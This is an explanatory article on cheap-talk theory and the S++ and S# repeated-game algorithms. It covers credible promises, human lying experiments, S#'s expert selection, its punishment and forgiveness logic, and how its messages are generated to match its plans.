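# Cheap-talk messages from AI agents and whether they match what the agents do

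## Cheap talk, and when a promise about one's own move can be believed

Cheap talk is communication that nobody can enforce and that doesn't itself change anyone's payoffs. Examples include a firm telling a rival that it will hold back production, or a computer program typing "I will cooperate this round" to the person it is playing against. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists built the theory with people and firms in mind, and researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that choose actions and often send messages about them to people or other programs.

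An agent has no reason to mislead a partner who wants exactly what it wants, but when their interests partly conflict, it can gain from sending a false message. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk does not change the payoffs directly, but listeners act on what they hear, and those actions change what everyone receives. How much a message can achieve therefore depends on the game. The paper rejects two common views about such situations, that cheap talk is worthless and that communication will lead players to an efficient result.

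### Games, messages and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A normal-form game lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions, which is a number measuring how much the player values the outcome. The players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's actions. With cheap talk, they exchange messages before choosing. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for many rounds, and each sees what happened in earlier rounds. *Cooperating with machines*, which tested the talking algorithm S# with human partners, mainly uses repeated normal-form games because they capture the core of the dilemmas people face with one another, although they leave out some of the complexity.

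The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known of these games. Each player can cooperate or defect. The running example uses the following payoffs, with player A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', is mutual defection. Each player then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

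Suppose A says "I will cooperate" before a single round, and A is selfish, meaning that it cares only about its own payoff. A will defect whether or not B believes the message, and B can work this out. Even if B believed the promise, B would have no reason to cooperate, because a player who expects cooperation earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The promise therefore changes neither player's action.

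### Babbling

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's messages do not depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's actions do not depend on the messages. The sender has no reason to choose messages carefully because the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to listen because the messages carry no information. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, even when both sides would gain from honest talk.

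Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low and a firm that thinks the two equally likely. Both sides want a high-ability applicant in the demanding job and a low-ability one in the undemanding job, so she has no reason to lie. But there is also an equilibrium in which the firm ignores her and always assigns the undemanding job, which is its better choice on average given what it knows, and she therefore has no reason to make her message informative. Farrell and Rabin call this equilibrium absurd. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to accept it. But if the applicant wants the demanding job whatever her ability, a firm that asks this has good reason to disbelieve her and learns nothing from her message.

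Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model talk that falls between full honesty and noise. In their model a sender observes a number and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium the sender divides the possible values into intervals and reports, in effect, only the interval that contains the true one. Farrell and Rabin explain why vagueness helps. Suppose an applicant of ability *t* would like the firm to believe that her ability is *t* + *b*. If the firm accepted exact claims but subtracted some amount from them, she would add that amount to her claim. With coarse claims, the least she can exaggerate is to claim the next interval, and that may get her a job she cannot handle. The larger *b* is, the coarser the claims must be.

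### Two tests for a statement of intention

The applicant's ability is fixed before she speaks. A player who announces an action, by contrast, can still choose another one afterwards, and the announcement may itself change which action is best, because it changes what the listener does. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to a statement of intention:

- It is *self-committing* if a speaker who thinks the listener believes it then wants to carry it out.
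- It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In an easy case, two colleagues want to have dinner together at any of three good restaurants. Each values a shared meal at 3 and eating apart at 0. If one says "I'm going to the second restaurant" and the other believes it, the speaker wants to go there. A speaker who was going to a different restaurant would not want to send the other to the second. The message therefore passes both tests, and the colleagues can use it to meet.

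A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. It is not self-committing because A still earns more by defecting if B believes it. It is not self-signalling because A wants B to believe it whatever A plans to do, since B's cooperation raises A's payoff from 1 to 5 if A defects and from 0 to 3 if A cooperates.

A promise can also be self-committing without being self-signalling. The standard example comes from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who decide separately whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

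| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says "I plan to hunt stag." If Calliope believes this, she will hunt stag too, and Artemis then earns 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to believe the message, because she earns 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope competes with her for rabbits. Since Artemis would send the message either way, Aumann concludes that Calliope learns nothing from it and that talk will not bring the two to the better equilibrium. Calliope also risks a lot by hunting stag, which is the better choice for her only if she thinks the chance that Artemis will do the same is at least 7/8.

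Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal in coordinating on the stag. They don't prove this, though the payoffs lend it some support. If Artemis is confident that Calliope will believe her, she does best by telling the truth, so she has a reason to lie only if she already expects Calliope to doubt her. The disagreement then depends on whether listeners start out trusting or suspicious, which can't be determined from the payoff table.

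The hunters agree on which outcome is best, but the players in the battle of the sexes do not. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If they go together, the one who gets the preferred event receives 2 and the other receives 1. If they go separately, both receive 0. The messages "I'm going to the opera" and "I'm going to the fight" each pass both tests. But if the two speak at once and name different events, the messages don't settle where they will go, and the players have to negotiate. Farrell and Rabin report that with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect, in every plausible equilibrium, at least the payoff they would get in the other's favorite equilibrium, which here is 1.

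### What repetition, punishment and reputation add

Promises are more believable when the players will meet again. Aumann (2005) says in a Nobel lecture that the theory of repeated games explains cooperation, trust, revenge and threats among players who pursue only their own interests. For example, suppose that the Prisoner's Dilemma above is repeated, with probability δ of another round after each one, and that B plays a trigger strategy, which offers a compromise and punishes a partner who departs from it. In the harshest version, B cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever.

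If A breaks a promise to cooperate, A receives 5 instead of 3 in the current round, a gain of 2. In every later round A receives 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 each time. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise therefore earns A at least as many points on average as breaking it when δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 7/8, A earns an average of 24 points by cooperating throughout and 12 by betraying in the first round.

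Under these conditions "I will cooperate as long as you do" is self-committing. It is still not self-signalling, because a player who plans to defect from the start also wants the partner's trust, which raises the first-round payoff from 1 to 5. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two competing firms, one of which proposes that both restrict their output. A firm that planned to break the agreement would also want to propose it, since it profits for as long as only its rival holds back. They add that the proposal would become self-signalling if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to collude. No such punishment is possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who defects in every round always gets at least the 1 that mutual defection gives.

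Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, because defection by both players in every round is an equilibrium however long the game lasts. The players have to settle on one of several equilibria, and a message can help by proposing one. If the players know which round is last, repetition no longer supports cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so selfish players defect there. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

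Reputation penalizes false messages as well as hostile acts. A partner who remembers a broken promise can ignore the liar's later messages, including true ones. This deters lying only if listeners gave weight to messages in the first place. In a babbling equilibrium, listeners ignore all messages, so a liar has no credibility to lose.

### What cheap talk does among people

People in laboratory games cooperate more than the theory's selfish player would, especially when they can communicate. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, drew this conclusion from 35 years of published Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes from games in which individual and group interests conflict, and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.01). Face-to-face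 discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46), and the written figure is the closer comparison for an AI agent that communicates by text. *Institutions and cooperation*, a larger meta-analysis of six decades of research, compared nine structural features of such games and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation the most.

Farrell and Rabin's explanation, which fits their two tests, is that many people behave as if they want to cooperate provided that the other person does, perhaps because they find mutual cooperation satisfying in itself. For these people the Prisoner's Dilemma resembles the stag hunt, so a promise to cooperate can be self-committing even in a single round.

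The meta-analyses measure how much people cooperated, but not how often they told the truth. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, measured both. Their 312 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and the computer reversed each player's chosen action with probability 1/8. About half of the participants also had to send one of two messages each round, saying that they had chosen either to cooperate or to defect. Unlike in the usual protocol, the partner saw the message only after choosing, together with the action the computer had carried out. The message therefore couldn't influence the current round, but a player could use it to pass off a defection as an accident and so affect the next one.

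In the version with high returns, where cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost, 78% of messages matched the intended action. With low returns, where the benefit was one and a half times the cost, 68% did. Almost all the lies came from players who defected and claimed to have cooperated. The overall rates also count honest announcements of defection, so they overstate how reliable a claim to have cooperated was. The shares Arechar and colleagues report imply that such a claim was true about two times in three with high returns and only about two times in five with low returns. Players admitted to roughly 60% of their defections in both versions, but to fewer than half of their first defections against a given partner. Nearly everyone lied at least once (92% of participants with high returns, 98% with low), though most lied in at most 30% of their messages.

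Players paid attention to the messages and discounted partners whose words repeatedly failed to match their actions. In the high-return game, a partner's action sometimes came out as a defection while the partner claimed to have cooperated. Players forgave this 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated and said so in the previous round, but only 16% of the time if the previous round had shown the same mismatch. When a partner defected and admitted it after a cooperative round, players forgave 29% of the time, so claiming to have cooperated earned some leniency, but only for a while.

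Messages raised first-round cooperation from 47% to 60% when returns were high. When returns were low, cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, a drop just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Arechar and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to incentives. With high returns, simple trigger strategies could sustain cooperation, and honest messages made players more willing to risk it. With low returns, those strategies could not sustain cooperation, so a claim of good intentions was not credible and may have made partners more suspicious.

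Lying also earned defectors more points in the low-return game. Players whose behavior best fitted a strategy of always defecting while claiming to cooperate earned 0.39 points a round, against 0.26 for those who always defected and said so. Yet the open defectors were about twice as common, at an estimated 41% of players against 20%. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may find lying psychologically uncomfortable, or that the open defectors never learned how much more they could earn by lying.

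## How S# decides what to do

S# extends S++, an older algorithm for playing repeated games, by adding the ability to send and read messages. The two behave identically when players cannot talk. S# draws its messages from the plans that S++ makes, so those plans determine what S# can truthfully announce.

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) introduced S++, an expert algorithm. Before the game starts, S++ computes a small set of complete strategies, called experts, and during the game it only has to learn which of them to follow. This makes it much faster than programs that learn from scratch what to do in each situation. Those programs often need thousands of rounds even in simple games, far more than a person will play.

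### Computing the compromises

S++ knows both players' payoffs and uses them to find outcomes that the two might agree on. For each joint action, meaning one action by each player, it computes a weighted sum:

*y* = *ω* × (own payoff) + (1 − *ω*) × (partner's payoff)

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1. S++ finds the joint action with the largest sum, then repeats the search with other weights.

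In the running example, mutual cooperation gives a sum of 3 whatever the weight. The sum is 5*ω* if S++ defects alone, 5(1 − *ω*) if the partner does, and 1 if both defect. With its own payoff listed first, S++ therefore arrives at (5, 0) when *ω* is above 0.6, (0, 5) when it is below 0.4, and (3, 3) in between. Mutual defection never gives the largest sum, because both players get more from mutual cooperation.

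S++ then adds solutions in which the players alternate between two of these outcomes from round to round. Alternating between (3, 3) and (5, 0) gives an average of (4, 1.5), and the other two pairs give (1.5, 4) and (2.5, 2.5). S++ leaves out longer cycles because partners would find them hard to recognize.

The method also works in games with many moves per round. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) applied it to a game in which two players share a small electricity grid that cannot power all their tasks. The game has 2,033 stages, so S++ searches for the best joint plan for the whole day instead of a single joint action. A weight of 0.1 on the first player's payoff produced a plan worth 11.3 to that player and 40.0 to the other, and a weight of 0.3 produced one worth 36.8 and 32.7. The search again yields a short list of more and less fair compromises,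 so S# can talk about fairness in the same terms in very different games.

The version of S++ that played with people keeps five compromises. One is the solution closest to equal treatment. A second gives one player the highest payoff that still leaves the other at least its maximin value, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. A third does the same with the players swapped. In the running example the maximin value is 1, so these three compromises are (3, 3), (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). S++ chooses the remaining two to be as far as possible from the others, so that the five cover a wide range.

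### The thirteen experts

Each compromise produces two experts: a trigger strategy and an "expectant follower" that plays the same part but never punishes. S# has three other experts.

| Expert | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger strategy | 5 | Plays its part of a compromise and punishes a partner who profits by departing from it |
| Expectant follower | 5 | Plays its part of a compromise and never punishes |
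| Maximin strategy | 1 | Secures the highest payoff it can guarantee against any partner |
| Preventative strategy | 1 | Keeps the two players' payoffs as close together as it can |
| Model-based learner | 1 | Predicts the partner's actions from past rounds and plays the best response |

Some of the trigger strategies aim for unfair outcomes. The one that aims at (4, 1.5) alternates between cooperating and defecting, but punishes its partner for any defection. The partner still does better by cooperating, since it would get only 1 from mutual defection. Game theorists call such a strategy a bully. The matching follower strategy for (1.5, 4) lets S++ accept this treatment from a partner who insists on it.

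The maximin strategy defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The preventative strategy, which Crandall named Bouncer, is meant for partners that cannot connect a punishment with what they did earlier, such as many learning programs with short memories. It predicts when the partner could gain by deviating and acts first to remove that gain, ignoring its own payoff. The model-based learner counts the partner's actions after each joint action and calculates the most profitable reply. Against a partner that always cooperates, it quickly learns to defect every time, so S++ can exploit unconditional cooperation as well as reward conditional cooperation.

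### How long a punishment lasts

S++ punishes a betrayal only until it has become unprofitable, whereas the trigger strategy in the previous section defected forever. During the punishment, S++ plays the strategy that minimizes the partner's best possible payoff. It returns to its offer once the partner's total payoff since the betrayal is lower than it would have been had the partner kept to the compromise.

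Suppose S++ offers mutual cooperation and the partner defects once. The partner gets 5 instead of 3. S++ then defects, which leaves the partner with at most 1 per round.

| Rounds of punishment | Partner's total after defecting | Total if the partner had cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 9 |

If the partner defects during the first round of punishment, it has only broken even, so S++ punishes for a second round. A partner that defects each time the offer resumes then earns 7 points every three rounds, an average of 2.33 per round, compared with 3 per round for mutual cooperation. If the partner cooperates during the first round of punishment, it gets 0. Its total over two rounds is then 5, less than the 6 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, so one round of punishment is enough.

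The original S++ also punishes for two rounds, but it calculates the length slightly differently. It keeps a running score, labeled "guilt", of how much the partner has gained from deviating. In the units of the running example, the defection adds the gain of 2 plus an extra 0.5, and each round of mutual defection subtracts 2. The score falls from 2.5 to 0.5 and then to 0, when punishment ends. Punishment for refusing the unfair offer of (4, 1.5) lasts longer, because a round of mutual defection gives the partner only half a point less on average than accepting would.

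Punishing lowers S++'s own score too. If the partner defects throughout, S++ gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points over the three rounds, compared with 9 if both cooperate throughout. Crandall therefore made the trigger strategies more lenient in games with many moves per round. They start to punish only when a deviation has substantially lowered their own expected payoff, which can prevent cycles of needless punishment.

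### Choosing which expert to follow

S++ chooses among its experts by aspiration learning, a method in which an agent compares what it earns with a standard that adjusts to experience. The standard is the aspiration level *α*, the average payoff per round that S++ currently treats as achievable. Each expert *e* also has a potential *ρ*, the highest average payoff that S++ can expect from following it. S++ considers only the experts whose potential meets the aspiration level at round *t*:

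*E*(*t*) = { *e* in *E* : *ρₑ*(*t*) ≥ *α*(*t*) }

Here *E* is the full set of thirteen experts. In Crandall's original version, a trigger strategy's potential is what it earns if the partner responds in its own best interest. A follower's potential is the value of its compromise if the partner's recent actions fit that compromise, and zero otherwise. The maximin strategy's potential is the payoff it guarantees.

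S++ follows the chosen expert for *m* rounds and then updates its aspiration level:

*α*(*t* + *m*) = *λᵐ* *α*(*t*) + (1 − *λᵐ*) *R*

*R* is the average payoff over those *m* rounds, and *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the aspiration level changes. The original S++ starts the aspiration level at the highest potential among its experts and uses *λ* = 0.99.

Suppose the aspiration level starts at 4, the potential of the trigger strategy that aims at (4, 1.5). S++ cooperates in the first round and the partner defects, so S++ gets 0. It punishes in the second round, the partner defects again, and S++ gets 1. Its average is 0.5, and the new aspiration level is 0.9801 × 4 + 0.0199 × 0.5, or about 3.93. The trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation has a potential of 3, so S++ does not yet consider it. If both players keep defecting, the aspiration level takes about 38 more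 rounds to fall to 3. With *λ* = 0.95 it would take about 8. A high *λ* keeps S++ pressing longer for a favorable deal, but a human partner may see little except defection for most of a 50-round game.

S++ then picks one expert from the reduced set by a satisficing rule, which accepts anything good enough instead of searching for the best. If the current expert's recent average payoff, *R*, meets the aspiration level, *α*, S++ keeps that expert. If *R* falls short, the original version keeps the expert with probability (*R*/*α*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of different joint actions that occurred during the period, and otherwise draws one at random. In the example, the probability is (0.5/3.93)², or about 2%. Once mutual cooperation yields 3 a round and the aspiration level has settled near 3, S++ almost always stays with the expert that produced the cooperation.

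Under this rule, S++ can drop a trigger strategy in the middle of a punishment if the results are disappointing. Its plans determine its next actions, but only while it keeps using the same expert.

In the original version, two overrides interrupt the normal process. S++ switches to the model-based learner if that expert is in the reduced set and has earned at least as much per round as any other. It switches to the maximin strategy if its total payoff falls too far below what that strategy would have guaranteed. The permitted shortfall was 100 points, with single payoffs between 0 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can fall at most 0.2 points per round below that guarantee, so the second override could not take effect within the first 500 rounds and would make no difference in a game of ordinary length with a person.

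### Why S++ narrows its choice

S++ takes its selection rule from an earlier algorithm called S, which chooses among all the experts from the start. Crandall found that S and three other expert algorithms spent many early rounds trying out poor experts. An agent that does this loses points, and its behavior is too incoherent for its partner to work out how to coordinate with it. In S++, the aspiration level rules out most experts early on, so the partner sees more consistent behavior.

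Crandall judged the algorithms by "disappointment", the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by always following its best expert, with the partner reacting to that expert. The more common measure, regret, makes the same comparison but holds the partner's actions fixed. The two measures can give opposite results. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last action. Over 20 rounds against it, a player who always cooperates averages 3 points a round and one who always defects averages 1.2. Yet the cooperator has high regret, because defecting against the same 20 cooperative actions would have earned 5 points each time, even though tit-for-tat would in fact have stopped cooperating.

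No algorithm can guarantee low disappointment against every partner. Crandall gives the example of a partner who cooperates forever if the agent plays one particular sequence of moves in the first 100 rounds, and defects forever otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the sequence has almost no chance of playing it. The argument for S++ therefore depends on how well it performs against partners it is likely to meet. In tests with twelve other algorithms and ten games, its average disappointment fell below 0.05 within 1,000 rounds, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

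### The comparison of 25 algorithms

In a much broader test, reported in *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues paired 25 algorithms with one another in two-player, two-action games. The games were drawn from a catalog of 144 structures that differ in how the players rank the four outcomes, and they lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures: average payoff, the share of partners against which an algorithm scored best, its worst relative result, its success in a simulated population where better-performing algorithms spread, and its results in two kinds of elimination tournament.

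Six measures at three lengths give 18 rankings. S++ came first in 15 of them and second in the other three.

| Algorithm | Mean rank | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 and 2 |
| Manipulator (tries a few strategies in a fixed order) | 3.7 | 2 and 8 |
| Bully (insists on the deal that favors it most) | 4.8 | 1 and 20 |
| S (the same selection rule without the narrowing) | 6.4 | 3 and 10 |
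| MBRL-1 (the model-based learner on its own) | 8.5 | 4 and 14 |
| Generalized generous tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 8 and 23 |
| Exp3 (minimizes regret) | 17.2 | 6 and 25 |
| Random choice | 24.4 | 23 and 25 |

In the longest games, Bully had the highest average payoff but ranked 20th on worst-case results, because it does badly against partners that won't give in. Strategies derived from tit-for-tat do well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not across the full range of games. The gap between S and S++ supports Crandall's explanation that narrowing the choice matters.

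S++ got these results without being especially cooperative. In Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to back down but both suffer if neither does, S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself and switched to fair experts only when that failed. It kept bullying a learning algorithm that gave in, and it gave in to Bully, which never backs down.

In the comparison, each player was assumed to know the other's payoffs exactly, which is rare outside a laboratory. In earlier tournaments, Crandall added random errors to each player's estimate of the other's payoffs. The errors hurt Bully and Manipulator substantially but S++ only slightly. A more serious limit is that every partner in these tests was a computer program.

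### Silent play with people

In the first user study in *Cooperating with machines*, people played four repeated games, each lasting at least 50 rounds, with S++, MBRL-1 and one another. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) appears to describe the same experiment. The 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, saw the payoff table but did not know whether their partner was a person or a program, or when the game would end. They earned between $5 and $15, depending on their points. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma from the running example with every payoff divided by five, and another was Chicken.

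Crandall and colleagues defined cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution so that they could compare it across games. This solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In the running example, the product is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 for mutual cooperation, 2.25 for taking turns to defect, and 1.5 for the unfair alternation with payoffs of (4, 1.5).

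S++ and its human partners played the cooperative solution in fewer than 30% of rounds. People paired with people also failed to cooperate consistently, and many pairs never found a good compromise, so human performance in these games was a low standard to match. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded from the payoffs that S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other, and they took this as a sign that such algorithms had matured. Two copies of S++ outscored human pairs in every game except Chicken, where the copies sometimes tried to bully each other for more than 50 rounds before settling on a fair solution.

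The preprint of *Cooperating with machines* hypothesizes that S++ failed to cooperate consistently with people because it could neither send cheap-talk messages nor respond to them. This is plausible given how S++ works. A silent trigger strategy can show its terms only through its actions, and a person who sees it defect can't tell whether it is punishing them, pressing an unfair offer or exploiting them. The person also can't know that it will cooperate again after two rounds of punishment. One sentence before the round could explain all of this, and a proposal from the person could lead S++ to a suitable expert without lengthy trial and error.

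The study could not test the hypothesis because nobody in it could talk. Human pairs did poorly, which fits the idea that silence was the obstacle, but also the idea that these games are simply hard. Later studies compared play with and without messages.

S++ was also unusually easy to extend so that it could send messages. Most learning algorithms store what they have learned as large sets of numbers that are hard to translate into statements about intentions. Each of S++'s trigger strategies, by contrast, already contains an offer, a condition for punishment and a point at which punishment ends, and S# can put these into words. S# also uses its partner's messages when it chooses an expert. If the partner proposes a plan, S# first looks for experts that fit the proposal and meet its aspiration level. If it finds none, it chooses as S++ would.

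## How S# turns fairness, punishment and forgiveness into messages

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues list three design aims for S#'s messages. The same mechanism should produce messages in any game. The messages should have fidelity, meaning that they match the agent's own plans and actions, and people should be able to understand them.

A message can easily meet two of these aims and miss the third. If S# reported that its aspiration level had fallen to 3.4, the message would be accurate and would work in any game, but most people wouldn't understand it. A programmer could write clear sentences for one game, but would have to start again for the next. Crandall and colleagues instead based the messages on five general principles that people know from dealing with one another: assessing how well things are going, fairness, expectations about behavior, punishment, and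 forgiveness. S++ already uses all five, but does not express them in words.

| Principle | Where S++ already contains it | What S# can say as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | It compares its payoffs, and the potential of each expert, with its aspiration level | That it is satisfied, or that higher payoffs are possible |
| Fairness | Its compromises range from equal to very unequal | That a proposal is unfair |
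| Expectations | Each trigger strategy and follower specifies moves for both players | What it wants both players to do |
| Punishment | A trigger strategy switches from its offer to a punishment | That it will punish, or has punished |
| Forgiveness | The trigger strategy switches back to its offer | That the punishment is over |

S# also assesses its partner by comparing how well the partner is doing with how well S# predicted it would do. This lets S# distinguish a deviation that benefited the partner from one that did not.

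S#'s announcements are honest for a different reason from the believable promises in Farrell and Rabin's theory. In that theory, a speaker sends whichever message benefits it most, so a listener has to work out whether the truth would benefit the speaker. S# selects an expert, and the expert's current state determines which messages S# can send. It never compares a true message with a false one. *Cooperating with machines* describes the messages as the algorithm's "stream of consciousness". Someone who knew this about S# could believe its announcements without working out its incentives. The people in the user studies didn't know they were playing with S#, because the computer interface hid their partner's identity.

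### The speech machine of a trigger strategy

S# automatically builds a Mealy machine for each expert. A Mealy machine is a model of a device that is always in one of a finite number of states. When an event occurs, the machine moves to a new state and produces an output. Both depend on the current state and on the event:

next state = *T*(current state, event)

output = *G*(current state, event)

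S# responds to events, such as the partner's defection, with speech acts, which are sentence types from a fixed list. The list had 19 types in the last of the three user studies. The choice of speech act depends on the state as well as the event, so the same move by the partner can lead to different sentences. If the partner defects while S#'s offer stands, S# complains. If the partner defects during a punishment, there is no offer to violate, so S# comments on the punishment instead.

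*Cooperating with machines* gives the most detail on the machine for a trigger strategy that offers the same joint action every round, such as mutual cooperation. In simplified form, the machine works as follows.

| Current state | Event | What S# says | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S# begins to follow this expert | States the plan and threatens to punish departures from it | Offer |
| Offer | The partner complies | Praises the partner | Offer |
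| Offer | The partner deviates without profiting | Complains | Offer |
| Offer | The partner deviates and profits | Complains and announces a punishment | Punishment |
| Punishment | The partner has not yet lost its gain | Expresses pleasure at lowering the partner's payoff | Punishment |
| Punishment | The partner has lost its gain | Forgives the partner and states the plan again | Offer |

At the start of a round, each player sends its messages before seeing the other's, and then both choose their actions. A set of messages from S# can therefore comment on the previous round and announce the next move.

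Suppose that in the running example, S# proposes before round 1 that both players always cooperate, and threatens to punish a partner who does not. Both cooperate, and S# praises the partner before round 2. The partner then defects. Before round 3, S# complains and announces a punishment, then defects. If the partner defects too, the punishment lasts a second round, so S# comments on the punishment before round 4 and then defects again. Before round 5, it forgives the partner and repeats the proposal, then cooperates.

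The machine separates complaints from punishments because some deviations do not help the partner. Suppose the plan is for the two players to take turns defecting alone. If the partner cooperates on its turn to defect, both players get 3, although the plan would have given the partner 5. The partner has departed from the plan without gaining from it, so S# has reason to complain but not to punish.

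Other experts have different machines. Only trigger strategies have machines that include punishment and forgiveness, because expectant followers never punish. A partner who receives a threat from S# can therefore also infer what kind of expert S# is using.

### From events to sentences

*How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) lists the internal events that make S# speak and the sentences it can use for each. The events stay the same across several styles of wording, which the paper calls personas. The table gives examples from a plain style and a friendly one.

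| Event inside S# | Category | Plain wording | Friendly wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects a new strategy with one joint action | 0 | "Let's always play" [joint action] | The same |
| Selects a new strategy that alternates | 1 | "Let's alternate between" [two joint actions] | The same |
| Names the move for the current round | 2 | "This round, let's play" [joint action] | The same |
| Backs up a new plan | 3 | "listen or be punished." | "if we can agree, we'll both benefit." |
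| Changes strategy | 4 | "I am going to explore other options." | "let's try something else." |
| Accepts a proposal | 5 | "I accept your proposal." | "good idea. I accept your proposal." |
| Rejects a proposal out of distrust | 6 | "I don't accept your proposal." | "please show me u are trustworthy." |
| Rejects a proposal that seems unfair | 7 | "I don't accept your proposal." | "a fairer proposal would work to your benefit." |
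| Believes both players could earn more | 8 | "we can get higher payoffs than this." | "your payoffs can be higher than this." |
| The partner defected | 9 | "that was not what I expected." | "this won't serve u long-term." |
| The partner profited from defecting | 10 | "I will punish u for this." | "a small penalty for u starting in the next round." |
| Has punished the partner | 11 | "I punished u." | "I'm really sorry I had to do that." |
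| Forgives the partner | 12 | "I am done punishing u." | "let's move on. I am sure we can get along." |
| Last round's payoff was satisfactory | 13 | Silence | "excellent! Thanks for cooperating with me." |
| The game begins | 14 | Silence | "Hey there! What do you think would be a fair outcome?" |

The proposals are worded identically in both styles because the wording comes directly from the expert's plan. The reactions differ a great deal. After punishing its partner, S# apologizes in the friendly style and gloats ("in your face.") in a third, hostile style. S# has no state that corresponds to regret or pleasure. The algorithm supplies the fact that it punished the partner, and the people who wrote the sentences supplied the feeling. S#'s messages therefore accurately report plans and events, but not emotions.

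The plain style also gives the partner less information, because S# uses the same words whether it rejects a proposal for unfairness or for lack of trust. A person who hears only "I don't accept your proposal" cannot tell whether to make a fairer offer or to start keeping promises.

Further rules prevent S# from repeating itself. Oudah and colleagues developed them by trial and error:

- S# states a long-term plan whenever it adopts one. It also repeats the current plan until it has made three such proposals in the game.
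- It names the current round's move during the first few rounds of a new plan, and again after forgiving the partner.
- A threat or its friendlier equivalent always accompanies a new plan. Later in the same plan, S# leaves it out half the time.
- S# works through the first five complaints in order. After that it stays silent on at least every second occasion.
- It works through a list of eight entries for forgiveness, some of which are silence, and after that it says nothing when it forgives.

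The last rule can leave a partner without useful information late in a long game. By the ninth time S# forgives the partner, it no longer sends a message saying so. It can still name the move for the coming round, and the partner may infer from this that the punishment is over.

### Four rounds with a human player

*Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games* (Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall, 2020) shows rounds 35 to 38 of a Prisoner's Dilemma between S# and a person. S# plays A to cooperate and B to defect, while the person plays C to cooperate and D to defect. The payoffs are 20 times those in the running example.

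| Round | S#'s action | Person's action | S#'s payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | B (defect) | D (defect) | 20 | 20 |
| 36 | B (defect) | C (cooperate) | 100 | 0 |
| 37 | B (defect) | C (cooperate) | 100 | 0 |
| 38 | A (cooperate) | C (cooperate) | 60 | 60 |

S# defected in rounds 35, 36 and 37, but for two different reasons. It sent no messages in the first two of those rounds. Its first sentences in round 37 indicate that it had been punishing the person. It then announced a new plan, which required it to defect in that round. Each sentence it sent corresponds to a step in the machine of a trigger strategy.

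| Round | S#'s sentence | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | "In your face!" | S# has just punished the person, who got 0 in round 36 |
| 37 | "I forgive you." | The punishment is complete |
| 37 | "Lets alternate between AC and BC." | S# states the trigger strategy's offer |
| 37 | "This round, lets play BC." | S# names the first move of the alternation |
| 37 | "Do as I say or I will punish you." | S# threatens to punish a departure from the offer |
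| 38 | "Excellent." | The person played C in round 37, as the offer required |
| 38 | "This round, lets play AC." | S# names the next move of the alternation |

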